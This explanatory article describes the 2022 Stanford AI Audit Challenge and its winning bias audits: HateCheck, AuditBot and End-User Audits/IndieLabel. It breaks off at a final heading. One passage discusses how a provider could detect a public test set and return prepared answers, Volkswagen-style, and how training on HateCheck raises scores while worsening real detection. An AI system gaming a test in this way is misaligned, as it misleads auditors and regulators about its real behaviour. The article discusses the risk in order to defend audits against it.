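# The Stanford AI Audit Challenge of 2022 and its prize-winning audits

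## The competition: what it asked for, who ran it and who won

The AI Audit Challenge was an international competition for tools that test AI systems for illegal discrimination. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) and Cyber Policy Center ran it, opening it in July 2022 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. They wanted tools that regulators, journalists and civil society groups could use on AI systems already in use at companies and public bodies. In 2023 the jury honoured four entries. HateCheck and AuditBot put fixed sets of questions to a system and score the answers, while End-User Audits and Ceteris Paribus let people without technical training direct the search for faults.

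Marietje Schaake and Jack Clark, two of the organisers, explained the reasons for the competition in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Launches AI Audit Challenge* (2022). They cited a New Jersey man whom police wrongly accused of shoplifting after a false facial recognition match, and an algorithm for predicting drug addiction that disadvantaged women. They argued that outsiders had no good way to find such faults.

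### The terms

An AI audit examines an AI system against a stated standard, which in this competition was mostly non-discrimination. Before the method was applied to software, social scientists sent people of different backgrounds to apply for housing or jobs in person and saw who succeeded. Later they sent applications by post, according to course slides from Penn HCI, the human–computer interaction group at the University of Pennsylvania. In a well-known case from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job advertisements with CVs under typically white or typically Black names and compared the replies. An auditor of a CV-screening program can similarly submit one CV under two names and compare the scores.

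In an external audit, people who neither built nor run a system examine it. The newsroom ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS is a deployed system, meaning one in actual use rather than a model that researchers study in a laboratory. External auditors often have only black-box access, which lets them choose inputs and see outputs but not the code, training data or internal workings. For example, someone who sends sentences to Google's sentiment-analysis service and records the scores has black-box access.

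A protected characteristic is a trait such as race, sex, religion or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. An employer who turns applicants away because they are Muslim discriminates directly. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule or input that does not name a protected group puts that group at an unjustified disadvantage. A lender that marks down certain postcodes may discriminate indirectly if most residents belong to one ethnic minority and the lender has no good reason for the rule. Deleting the race column from a dataset used by software does not prevent this, because the postcodes remain.

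### From a workshop to a contest

The idea of a contest came from Toronto. In December 2020 the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society held an online symposium on AI governance with a social science centre at Stanford. It was the first event in a programme the institute ran with the Rockefeller Foundation. The programme responded to the complaint that companies and international bodies had drafted plenty of ethical principles for AI, but very few practical measures had followed (Jankovic, 2021, *SRI and the Rockefeller Foundation partner on building tangible solutions*).

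Workshops followed from 23 March to 29 April 2021, to prepare three to five concrete projects for launch, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *A solutions-oriented workshop series*. Each team took a problem, designed a prototype, pitched it to a panel, revised it and presented the final version to the organisation that had sponsored the problem. One team had to find a way to encourage new techniques for auditing AI. It chose a contest as the best way to reach a wide range of designers, according to the institute's *New AI Audit Challenge seeks designs for detecting bias in AI systems*. Other projects included a certificate for responsible AI systems and a shared platform for exchanging data.

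The Rockefeller Foundation had given the Toronto institute a grant for papers, project briefs and an online convening on AI governance. It then gave Stanford $109,659 for the period from 30 September 2021 to 29 September 2023. According to the foundation's *The Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University 2021* (2021), the grant was for a competition to create "third-party auditing systems" that would help people understand the potential harm of new AI tools and inform regulation.

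Jack Clark, Marietje Schaake and Rob Reich chaired the challenge. Clark was a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Schaake was international policy director at the Cyber Policy Center and a policy fellow at HAI. Both also sat on the Toronto institute's advisory board. Reich was a faculty associate director of HAI. At the launch, Stanford HAI named three members of the jury: Deborah Raji, a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation; Abhishek Gupta, founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute; and William Isaac, a senior research scientist at DeepMind. A separate advisory board was to help entrants understand how AI models and legal obligations interact. Its members included Safiya Noble, a professor at UCLA; Eileen Donahoe, a former US ambassador to the United Nations; and Gillian Hadfield, who directed the Toronto institute where the idea had begun.

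### Rules and scoring

Entries opened on 11 July 2022 and closed on 10 October. Any person or organisation in the world, except public administrations, could enter as often as they liked. The exception excluded regulators, who were among the intended users. Entrants kept their intellectual property and could spend any prize money as they wished.

Stanford HAI's *AI Audit Challenge*, the competition's official page, set out two main kinds of system for entrants to examine. The first was deployed systems, such as COMPAS, the text generator GPT-3 and the Danish police platform POL-INTEL. The second was open-source models that companies build into their products, such as the language model BERT and the image-recognition family YOLO. The organisers included these models because anyone can download BERT, and both Google and Microsoft used it in their search engines. Testing such a model gives weaker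 evidence about the product, though. A fault in BERT is a reason to suspect the search engine, but the company adds further training and filtering, so only a test of the finished product can show whether the fault remains.

The jury was to award points under eight headings:

- Insights: what people learned by using the tool.
- Alignment: how well the audit fitted legal and policy needs.
- Impact: how many people would benefit.
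- Ease of use: whether the intended users could operate it.
- Scalability: whether it would work at scale or in other settings.
- Replicability: whether other users would get the same results from the same systems.
- Documentation: how well the entrants explained their findings.
- Sustainability: whether the tool was financially and environmentally sustainable.

The list's eight headings include neither novelty nor a direct check that a tool's results are correct. Replicability is the closest to such a check, but a badly designed test can give the same wrong answer every time. Only one of the eight headings concerns the law, although the competition was about illegal discrimination.

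The organisers expected people to ask how the competition differed from the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the main academic meeting in the field. They answered that they would directly fund the use and demonstration of tools. They described themselves as "less motivated by publishing in academic journals" and wanted software that a regulator or reporter could act on. A paper reports findings on one system at one time, and companies change their systems, but a reporter with a working tool can run the test again next month or run it on a competitor. The headings for ease of use, replicability and documentation all follow from this emphasis on reusable tools.

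### Four awards instead of a ranking

The original plan was to award two first prizes of $25,000 each, along with smaller second and third prizes. The Schwartz Reisman Institute put the total pool at $71,000, which left $21,000 for the lower places. If the whole pool came from the Rockefeller grant, it used just under two-thirds of the grant.

The jury instead gave four "horizontal awards", each for a quality that made the project stand out, and did not rank the winners. Stanford HAI's *Advancing AI Audit* (2023), the programme of an online showcase on 27 June 2023, names each award.

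| Award | Winner | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Award for the Greatest Potential | AuditBot | Neal Lathia, listed under Monzo Bank, UK |
| Award for Most Promising for Auditing LLMs (large language models) | Ceteris Paribus | Adarsh Jeewajee, Edward Chen and four others, all listed under Stanford |
| Award for Most Innovative and Empowering to the Public | End-User Audits | Michelle S. Lam and five others, from Stanford and the University of Pennsylvania |
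| Award for Best Holistic Evaluation and Benchmarking | HateCheck | Paul Röttger, Hannah Rose Kirk and Bertie Vidgen, University of Oxford |

The organisers do not appear to have published how much they paid the winners. An equal split of the announced pool would have been $17,750 a team, but no public source confirms that they split it equally or paid out all of it.

There was a fair argument for dropping the ranking. HateCheck is a collection of more than 36,000 test cases in eleven languages, and AuditBot was a program that one engineer had written to check one Google service every week. Ranking them would have meant deciding whether thoroughness counts for more than promise. But dropping the ranking left the intended users worse off, because a regulator choosing among the four learns what the jury liked about each but not how they compare under the eight headings.

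### The nineteen finalists

Stanford HAI's *AI Audit Challenge 2023 Finalists* lists nineteen projects, including the four winners. Ten tested systems that read or write text, among them hate speech filters, a disinformation classifier and the models behind chatbots. Three dealt with images. One of these, FACIA, prompted image generators with job titles and character traits, then measured the skin tone and apparent gender of the people in the pictures. Four dealt with systems that score people or make decisions about them. The other two were IBM Research's audit of synthetic data (artificial data that developers use in place of real personal records) and Carnegie Mellon University's Zeno, a general platform for examining almost any model.

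Text is easy to audit because anyone can write a sentence, change one word and resubmit it. Software that scores people was at least as relevant to the organisers' concern with illegal discrimination, but it was much harder to get access to. Two finalists demonstrated their tools on COMPAS material, though neither reported a new test of the program itself. Credo AI recreated ProPublica's earlier audit, and a team at the University of Texas at Austin examined a model it had built from COMPAS data. A group led from the University of Leeds did test a scoring tool in current use, which estimates a patient's risk of dying within 30 days of surgery. It found that the tool treated men and women alike by one measure, statistical parity, which requires each group to have the same chance of a given result. Two members of the group worked for National Health Service hospital trusts, which may have helped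 with access.

Two finalists, LUCID and Tobias, relied on a system that another finalist, Crowd-Audit, was auditing. They measured bias in language models partly with scores from Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates how toxic a comment is. Crowd-Audit gathered ordinary users' reports of Perspective's mistakes. If Perspective wrongly marks harmless sentences about some group as toxic, that error can appear in LUCID's and Tobias's results as bias in the language model.

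OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, during the judging and seven weeks after entries closed. Three finalists nevertheless mention it in their published descriptions, so they must have revised their entries after the deadline. The organisers had promised workshops for revising entries. An award for auditing large language models was more topical in June 2023 than anyone could have foreseen when the rules came out.

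Going by the affiliation of each lead entrant, five finalists came from companies, five from Stanford, six from other universities and three from other organisations. The five from companies include Lathia, although AuditBot was a one-person project and he had left the bank by the time he presented it. Stanford, which hosted the competition, led about a quarter of the finalists and half of the winners. The numbers are too small to suggest favouritism. If the jury had picked four finalists at random, Stanford would have had two or more winners about 27 per cent of the time. Stanford HAI called the jury independent, and the three jurors it named at the launch all had their main posts elsewhere, though Raji had also become a graduate fellow at a Stanford law and technology lab that June, according to Raji's CV.

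### A prize compared with a grant

Paying outsiders to look for bias in AI systems was still a new idea in 2022. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) had recommended bounties for people who discover and report such bias, along with third-party audits. Twitter tried a bounty in the summer of 2021, awarding $7,000 to people who identified harms in its image-cropping software (Tech Brew, *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias*, 2021). Rumman Chowdhury, who led that contest with a colleague, later helped organise the Stanford showcase. Twitter paid for findings about a single system it had chosen itself, while Stanford paid for tools that other people could use to audit companies that had not volunteered.

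A prize of this kind pays for work already done. Röttger and colleagues had published HateCheck in 2021, a year before the challenge opened, so the prospect of an award cannot have prompted it. The award could still draw regulators' attention to a tool they might not have met in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference, and perhaps help pay for more languages. The scoring had no heading for novelty, which gave a mature, well-documented project an advantage from the start. The later SafeBench competition, by contrast, asked for new AI safety benchmarks and gave $250,000 to eight of them, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*.

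Lathia's *AuditBot* presents results from October to December 2022, starting in the month entries closed, and its slides end with a list of things still to build. The award for "greatest potential" was similar to a grant, but it did not require Lathia to build them.

The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, ran a grant programme for audit tools at almost the same time. Its Technology Fund had already supported five projects on bias and transparency with up to $50,000 each (Mozilla, *2022 Bias and Transparency in AI*). The fund's second call, open from 6 September to 5 October (Mozilla, 2022), fell entirely within Stanford's entry period. It was only for audit tools, which it defined broadly to include documentation templates and tools that companies use on themselves. *What's Ahead* (Jayasuriya, 2024) reports that eight projects received $50,000 each. The total of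 $400,000 was more than five times Stanford's announced pool.

Several of the eight projects Mozilla funded already had working tools, including Zeno, which was also a Stanford finalist, but the fund was paying for the next stage of the work. The Finnish group Check First had run a pilot in Belgium that simulated social media users to record what the platforms recommended to them. According to Mozilla's *Auditing AI* (2023), it planned to install 14 more monitoring devices in seven countries. Another project would collect screening reports from tenants whom landlords had turned down, and a third would gather data from gig workers on platforms such as Uber. Work like this costs money before it produces anything to show a jury, and nothing on Stanford's list of finalists closely resembles it. Unlike Stanford's challenge, Mozilla's fund was not confined to discrimination, so the method of payment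 may explain only part of the contrast.

Upkeep was a problem under both the Stanford prize and Mozilla's fund. Stanford asked entrants whether their tools were financially sustainable but offered no continuing support with the prize. Mozilla funded one project, AI Forensics, in both 2022 and 2023, but in 2024 it redirected the fund to AI for environmental justice.

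## Audits that run fixed tests: HateCheck and AuditBot

HateCheck and AuditBot are fixed-test audits, in which the auditor chooses the questions and the correct answers in advance, so anyone with black-box access can repeat the test. HateCheck tests software that detects hate speech. AuditBot tested a single Google service with questions from a public dataset.

### Building HateCheck

Developers usually test a hate speech detector on posts held back from the collection they trained it on. This can make the detector look better than it is. If nearly every post in the collection that contains a certain word is hateful, the detector can learn to react to the word alone and still score well. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem with functional tests, a method borrowed from software engineering. Each test checks one specific ability using a set of cases with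 known right answers.

HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. Its list of protected groups broadly follows discrimination law, including Britain's Equality Act 2010 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. To decide which abilities to test, the team reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American NGOs that work on online hate. Most of the interviewees had no technical background, and most had been targets of online hate. Several complained that moderation systems flag people who quote a hateful remark to condemn it, a practice researchers call counter-speech.

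The review and interviews produced 59 candidate abilities, which the team cut to 29. It dropped those that depend on images, other languages or the surrounding conversation, and those where people disagree about the right answer, such as humour. Of the 29 tests, 18 contain hateful sentences and 11 contain harmless ones that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants" as a contrast to "I hate immigrants". A detector that relies on the word "immigrants" will get one of the two wrong.

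The team generated 3,495 of the 3,901 original cases from templates such as "I hate [IDENTITY]", which it filled in with women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Two sentences from the same template form a counterfactual pair, which differs only in the group mentioned. The team wrote the other 406 cases one by one. Five trained annotators then judged each case. The team removed 22 cases on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended answer, along with all other cases from the same templates. That left 3,728 cases, of which 2,563 are hateful and 1,165 are not.

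### Perspective API in December 2020

Publishers use Perspective API, Google Jigsaw's free toxicity-scoring service, to moderate comments. An API lets outside software send inputs to a company's system and receive its outputs. Perspective takes a comment and returns scores for qualities such as "toxicity" and "profanity". Röttger and colleagues used the "identity attack" score, the closest to their definition of hate speech, and counted anything scoring above 50 per cent as "hateful".

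Perspective gave the right answer on 76.6 per cent of cases, only modestly better than the 68.8 per cent a program would have scored by calling every case hateful. It was right on 89.5 per cent of the hateful cases but only 48.2 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Test | What the cases look like | Right answer | Cases | Perspective correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | A threat to shoot members of a group | Hateful | 133 | 100.0% |
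| Harmless swearing | Cursing over forgotten keys | Not hateful | 100 | 98.0% |
| Positive statements | "I love immigrants" | Not hateful | 189 | 54.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | Group members using a slur for themselves | Not hateful | 81 | 28.4% |
| Quoted counter-speech | Repeating an insult to condemn it | Not hateful | 173 | 15.6% |
| Negated hate | "No Muslim deserves to die" | Not hateful | 133 | 3.8% |

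Perspective distinguished harmless swearing from hateful swearing, so it was not simply matching rude words. It came close to doing that with slurs, misclassifying all 51 cases built on three particular reclaimed slurs. A black-box test cannot determine the cause of such errors. The training examples may have been unbalanced, or the model may have been unable to register how "no" changes the meaning of the rest of a sentence.

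Perspective's results by target group look much better. On 421 sentences that differed only in the group named, it scored between 79.6 and 80.8 per cent for all seven groups, so an auditor who checked only for equal accuracy would have passed it. One of the academic models in the same study scored 34.9 per cent for women and about 70 per cent for the other groups.

But a system can be equally accurate for every group and still silence the people it should protect. A filter set to this score would have hidden nearly every sentence saying that no Muslim deserves to die, which Muslims and their defenders have more reason than most to write. It would have done the same to sentences defending the other six groups, so comparing the groups would not reveal the error. The comparison also leaves out reclaimed slurs, because each slur belongs to a particular group and has no exact equivalent for the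 other six.

### What a pass proves

Failing a functional test is good evidence that a model has a fault, at least on sentences of that kind, but passing is much weaker evidence of quality. Röttger and colleagues call this "negative predictive power", meaning that a good result shows only that one particular weakness is absent. HateCheck consists of short, isolated English sentences about seven groups, while real abuse is often longer, part of a conversation, in another language or aimed at other groups.

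In *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025), Willats, Pennington and colleagues put three new targets into HateCheck's templates: Trump voters, homeless people and furries (a subculture whose members identify with animal characters). Perspective's identity-attack score had detected 81 per cent of the hateful sentences about the original groups, but it missed most of those about the new ones. This may not be a fault, since few discrimination laws protect any of the three. But it means a HateCheck score can't be assumed to hold for groups outside the test.

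Language also changes. "Gammon" was a kind of ham before it became a political insult in Britain. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) ranked 20 language models on HateCheck and on two tests of changing language, one using Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and the other using newly coined words. The HateCheck ranking had correlations of −0.27 and −0.07 with the other two rankings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With so few models, neither figure differs reliably from zero, so the study does not show that models with good HateCheck scores do worse on new language, but a buyer could not have used the HateCheck ranking to predict the other two.

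### Later versions and current models

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to ten more languages, including Arabic and Spanish, with 36,582 cases. Native speakers adapted the English sentences instead of translating them literally, and chose target groups to suit each language, such as lower-caste people in Hindi. The new tests leave out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of the ten languages. An auditor working in Polish or Hindi therefore cannot check for one of the most serious faults found in English with these tests.

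Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) wrote 3,930 cases for *Hatemoji*, which tests seven abilities in detecting hate expressed with emoji. In one test, a neutral sentence such as "My new manager is a woman" becomes hateful when a hostile emoji follows it. They found weaknesses in Perspective and in academic models, then collected 5,912 training examples and built detectors that did substantially better. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026), the newest regional version, covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The models it examined did worst on slang and, like earlier models, had trouble with counter-speech.

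Models have had the most persistent trouble with counter-speech. Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023) tested GPT-3.5 in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*. The model caught nearly all the hateful English sentences but classified fewer than half of the counter-speech cases correctly in almost every language. For quoted counter-speech in Arabic, it classified only 1.4 per cent correctly. Among the open models tested in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama-3 misclassified about 94 per cent of the quoted cases and Mistral about 77 per cent.

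Newer systems do far better. Willats and colleagues found that the hate categories of OpenAI's moderation service flagged every hateful case in HateCheck and only 23 of the 1,165 harmless ones. When they counted a flag in any harm category, the number of harmless cases flagged rose to 413, so the result depends heavily on which categories the auditor counts.

For *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck in September 2026 on four current language models, all from Chinese companies. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on hateful and harmless cases, was between 95 and 97 per cent, compared with about 69 per cent for Perspective in 2020. Even the weakest of the four on quoted counter-speech, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, got 84 per cent of those cases right.

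But two of the four missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, Hy4 Preview by 8.3 percentage points and DeepSeek Flash by 4.4. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but classed the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as protected, to the instructions. The gaps for women narrowed slightly, but the change could be due to chance. Hy4 had also missed hate against immigrants 2.9 points more often than the same hate against other groups. That gap grew to 6.7 points with the added definition, which does not list immigrants by name.

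Perspective in 2020 was equally inaccurate for every group, while Hy4 is accurate overall but worse at catching hate against women and immigrants. HateCheck breaks down results by ability and by group, and an auditor needs both breakdowns to catch these two faults.

HateCheck's correct answers also depend on a judgement about what counts as hate. All four models were marked wrong on the same 26 cases, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels that example as not hateful because it names no protected group, though many moderators would want to remove it anyway.

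### AuditBot: the same test every week

Lathia built AuditBot to repeat a test automatically and so catch changes in the model behind an API. It combines two existing ideas, the model card and the status page. A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, its known limits and how well it performs. The model's developer usually writes it, and it goes out of date unless somebody revises it by hand. A status page, common in the software industry, is a web page that shows whether an online service is running and how quickly it responds. It is always current but doesn't show how good the service's answers are, which AuditBot's version was meant to do.

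Each week the program went through four steps:

1. It fetched a public dataset with known answers from Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets and models.
2. It sent every entry to the API and recorded the prediction.
3. It calculated performance scores and kept a sample of the errors.
4. It published the results online, adding to a dated record.

Lathia tried AuditBot on Google's sentiment-analysis service, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, using sentences from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes. AuditBot detected no improvement or decline from October to December 2022. Google's service had an F1 score of 0.77, and two freely available models each scored 0.66.

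F1 combines precision (P), the share of the items a system marks positive that really are positive, with recall (R), the share of the truly positive items that it finds. The formula is F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Suppose a program marks 120 reviews as positive, 80 of them correctly, and there are 100 positive reviews in all. Its precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.73, out of a maximum of 1.

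Lathia warned that the comparison with the open models might be unfair, since nobody outside Google knows what data it used to train its model. If that data included these film reviews, the model had already been trained on the answers. The dataset also has as many positive sentences as negative ones, so a program that labelled every sentence positive would have an F1 of about 0.67. Unless Lathia averaged the score over both classes, the open models did no better than such a program, and beating them means little.

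These results measure general accuracy, not discrimination. Film reviews have no labels for race, sex or religion, and a single F1 score would not show whether the service treated sentences about one group more harshly. The design is more promising than the demonstration, because AuditBot can run any dataset that has known answers, including HateCheck.

### A change is easier to see than an improvement

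Suppose an auditor sends the same 100 comments to a system every week, 90 about films and 10 that mention a disability. In the first week the system gets 72 of the film comments and 8 of the disability comments right, for a score of 80. In the second week it gets 79 of the film comments right but only 4 of the disability comments, for a score of 83. If the system normally gives the same answer to the same input, the auditor can be sure that it has changed. Whether it is better depends on how it will be used. On a forum where half the comments mention a disability, its accuracy would have fallen from 80 per cent to about 64.

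In *Model ChangeLists*, Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024) compared six commercial APIs before and after an update and found 63 kinds of input on which performance got worse even though the update had improved the average. Google's image-tagging service improved overall between 2020 and 2022, and a weekly F1 score like AuditBot's would have shown that improvement, but the service's accuracy at tagging people in black-and-white photographs fell by 17.7 percentage points.

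Willats and colleagues repeated the HateCheck test on Perspective in April and May 2025, using the same identity-attack score and cutoff. Vidgen, a co-author of HateCheck, took part, and the team was comparing Perspective with a product of its own employer, Contextual AI. Perspective was right on 78.6 per cent of the harmless cases, up from 48.2 in 2020, but on only 81.2 per cent of the hateful ones, down from 89.5. That is about 354 fewer wrong flags and 213 more missed attacks. On these results, the 2025 version is better if the two errors are equally bad, but the 2020 version is better if a missed attack is twice as bad as a wrong flag. Two-thirds of HateCheck's cases are hateful, however, while on most forums harmless comments are far more common, which favours the newer version.

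### Gaming a public test

Lathia pointed out that because AuditBot uses a public dataset, a company could recognise its entries and return specially prepared answers. Volkswagen did something similar when it sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions only while the tests ran. Lathia did not accuse Google of doing this.

HateCheck has the same weakness because anyone can download its sentences and the right answers. A developer could deliberately train a model on them, or they could end up in its training data by accident. That makes a near-perfect score in 2025, more than four years after publication, harder to interpret.

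In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained models on part of HateCheck and tested them on the rest. Scores rose sharply, even on abilities and groups that the researchers had left out of the training. But the same models became worse on real tweets, so a model can score higher on HateCheck and still be a worse detector.

Auditors can guard against gaming by writing new questions, which templates make easy. They need new sentence patterns as well as new groups, because the trained models also improved on groups they had not been trained on. Keeping the questions secret would work better against gaming, but outsiders would then have to trust the auditor's word. One compromise is to withhold some questions until the test is over and then publish them.

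### The closure of Perspective API

Repeating a test also requires that the system still exists. Google will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and a drop in demand for a separate tool. It offers users no direct help in moving to another service.

The closure matters beyond comment moderation because researchers also used Perspective to measure toxicity. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study it and found that Jigsaw had retrained the model without announcing it, so results from different dates were not comparable. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) took about 99,000 text fragments that other researchers had scored with Perspective before September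 2020 and scored them again in February 2023. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. When they rescored the outputs of 37 language models on a public leaderboard, one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

Jigsaw announced some updates but warned users that scores might also change without notice. Even in September 2026, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) could not establish whether the model had changed since an earlier study. A public weekly record like the one AuditBot kept for Google's sentiment service would have narrowed down when the scores changed, though not why.

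Company ownership also hid the causes of bias. Outsiders could measure that Perspective flagged African-American English too often, but Jigsaw did not document who had labelled the training examples or what instructions they had received. AI developers used Perspective both to filter the text their language models learned from and to grade the finished models, so the grading could not reveal that the filter had wrongly removed a dialect. Hartmann and colleagues rightly note that Jigsaw published far more about its faults than its closed competitors did, so the volume of criticism does not prove that Perspective was worse.

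They have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, and they have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the labelling guidelines. Meta set a precedent in 2022 when it handed Dynabench, a testing platform, to the non-profit MLCommons instead of closing it. The saved scores will let researchers check old results and compare new tools with Perspective on the same texts. But from January nobody will be able to change one word in a sentence and see the effect on Perspective's score, which is how HateCheck found the faults.

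## Audits steered by people without technical training: End-User Audits and Ceteris Paribus

HateCheck tests quoted insults partly because NGO staff had complained about them, and auditors who had never heard the complaint would probably not have written that test. End-User Audits and Ceteris Paribus both start from the problem that experts test only what they think to test. Both let people who know the harm choose what to test, and both use software to extend one person's judgement to far more examples than that person could check alone.

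### How IndieLabel works

*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) proposed audits of a whole system led by users without technical training. The main obstacle is labour. Anyone can complain about one deleted comment, but a claim about the whole system needs evidence from thousands of comments, and few people will rate that many. The team's web tool, IndieLabel, uses a few of a person's ratings to predict the rest. They tried it on Perspective API, which experts had already audited, so they could compare the users' findings with the experts'.

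Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the steps:

1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The set covers the whole range, with extra comments near the line between toxic and non-toxic.
2. In about 30 seconds the program trains a model of the user's opinions and predicts how the user would rate a much larger collection.
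3. The user picks a topic from a menu or makes one up. A chart shows where Perspective agrees and disagrees with the predicted ratings.
4. The user reads the disputed comments, selects examples, adds notes and produces a report for the developers.

An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

The second step uses collaborative filtering, which film sites use to guess what a customer will like from the tastes of similar customers. In this invented example, 0 means not at all toxic and 4 means extremely toxic.

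| Comment | Asha | Ben | Carla | New user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild swearing | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Veiled remark about immigrants | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Personal insult | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reclaimed slur | 0 | 4 | 1 | ? |

The new user rated three comments much as Asha and Carla did, and very differently from Ben. A simple program would predict the new user's rating of the fourth comment by averaging Asha's and Carla's ratings, which gives 0.5. If Perspective scores that comment as toxic, the tool lists it as a possible error.

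Lam, in *indie-label*, the tool's public code, uses a more elaborate version called matrix factorisation. It predicts a rating as

rating = μ + b(user) + b(comment) + p(user) · q(comment)

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b(user) is how harshly this user rates in general, and b(comment) is how toxic people in general find this comment. The last term measures how well the user's particular tastes match the comment's features, both of which the program learns from the pattern of ratings. With values of 1.5, −0.2, 0.4 and −1.1, the prediction is 0.6. A program can estimate a user's general harshness from a few ratings, but it needs more to learn their particular tastes. With only 20 ratings, such a method tends to predict roughly the average rater's view, so it probably does worst for people with unusual views, who may be the people whose experience the experts have missed.

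Besides black-box access, the method also needs a record of how each person rated each comment. Developers often reduce these ratings to an average or keep them private. Lam suggested adapting IndieLabel to social media feeds or software that rates job applicants, and said outside groups could run audits without a company's consent. They would first have to obtain a suitable dataset. For a hiring tool, they would need to find many people who had each judged the same applicants.

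### What the participants found

Lam and her colleagues tested IndieLabel with 17 people without technical training. *IndieLabel* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022), the guide to the study's software, lists two set audits and one free-form audit for each participant. In one set audit, a chosen group's opinions replaced the participant's own. The public code lets a user select such a group by traits including race, gender, politics and sexual orientation, and takes the median of its members' ratings.

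The participants found the same kinds of fault as earlier expert audits, as well as problems that Lam and colleagues call "previously underreported". Perspective gave low scores to veiled hate that spreads stigma without an obvious insult, and high scores to slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. Some participants also found that it flagged too much discussion of sensitive subjects such as race and sexual assault.

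HateCheck had already found that Perspective mishandles reclaimed slurs, so "underreported" is the right word for that fault. Stanford HAI goes further and lists reclaimed slurs among topics that expert auditors had been unaware of. The study is better evidence that lay people can find serious faults quickly than that experts could not have found them. HateCheck took a research team to build, while each participant needed about half an hour per audit once the study's tool existed.

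The participants sometimes disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when the writer used it as an insult. Others considered the word ableist and wanted it kept out of their community altogether, so no setting of a single toxicity filter could satisfy both groups.

### When a disagreement is a fault

IndieLabel compares Perspective's output with a prediction of one user's opinion. When the two differ, Perspective may have scored the comment wrongly, the user may have different values from the people who trained Perspective, or IndieLabel may have predicted the user's opinion wrongly.

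Wrong guesses can make up a large share of the list. Suppose the user disagrees with Perspective about 500 of 5,000 comments. If the program correctly predicts which side of the line the user would take 90 per cent of the time, it lists 450 of the real disagreements. It also lists 450 of the 4,500 comments on which the user and Perspective agree, so half the list is wrong. The user can remove these errors by reading the list, which makes the fourth step essential, but the chart for the whole topic still contains errors, and 50 real disagreements never reach the list.

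The accuracy of these predictions therefore matters a great deal. Stanford HAI reports that the team showed 20 ratings to be enough, but it gives no error figure. The study's software required at least 40 ratings, and according to a comment in the code, the team held some back from training, which would have let them check the predictions. The public version trains on three-quarters of a user's ratings, or 15 out of 20. It calculates an error on held-back ratings, then discards the result.

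Lam's code grades each user's model as "good" if its average error is below one point on the scale, but it calculates this "error" as the gap between the predicted ratings and Perspective's scores. A user who strongly and consistently disagrees with Perspective would get a poor grade and a suggestion to rate more comments, even if the model predicted all their ratings correctly.

Differences in values are harder to deal with, because they remain even after someone rereads the comments. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared people's toxicity ratings with Perspective's scores and found a correlation of only 0.39. On the comments that Perspective scored highest, participants agreed with it about half the time. Almost anyone who audits Perspective against their own opinion will therefore find many disagreements, so a long list of them is weak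 evidence of a fault.

Lam thinks developers should see these differences and make a deliberate choice. Lam sees a clear case for changing the system when participants agree that it is failing. If they disagree, the reports are meant to make developers aware of a wider range of views, but developers still decide "where they want their system to align".

This is a reasonable answer for a company that wants advice. It is less useful to a regulator, who has to prove illegal discrimination regardless of what the developer prefers. An IndieLabel report can help the regulator decide what to investigate. If several users say that Perspective gives comments containing a reclaimed slur too high a toxicity score, the next step is to test Perspective on many sentences containing that slur and ask members of the group that reclaimed it to judge those sentences.

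Gordon, a co-author of the study, also worked on jury learning, which lets a classifier's operator choose the mix of people whose judgements it should follow. This makes the choice of values visible but still leaves it to the operator. In a test that Stanford HAI describes, content moderators chose panels more diverse than the full set of people who had labelled the data, and the panels changed 14 per cent of toxicity decisions.

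### From a study to a public tool

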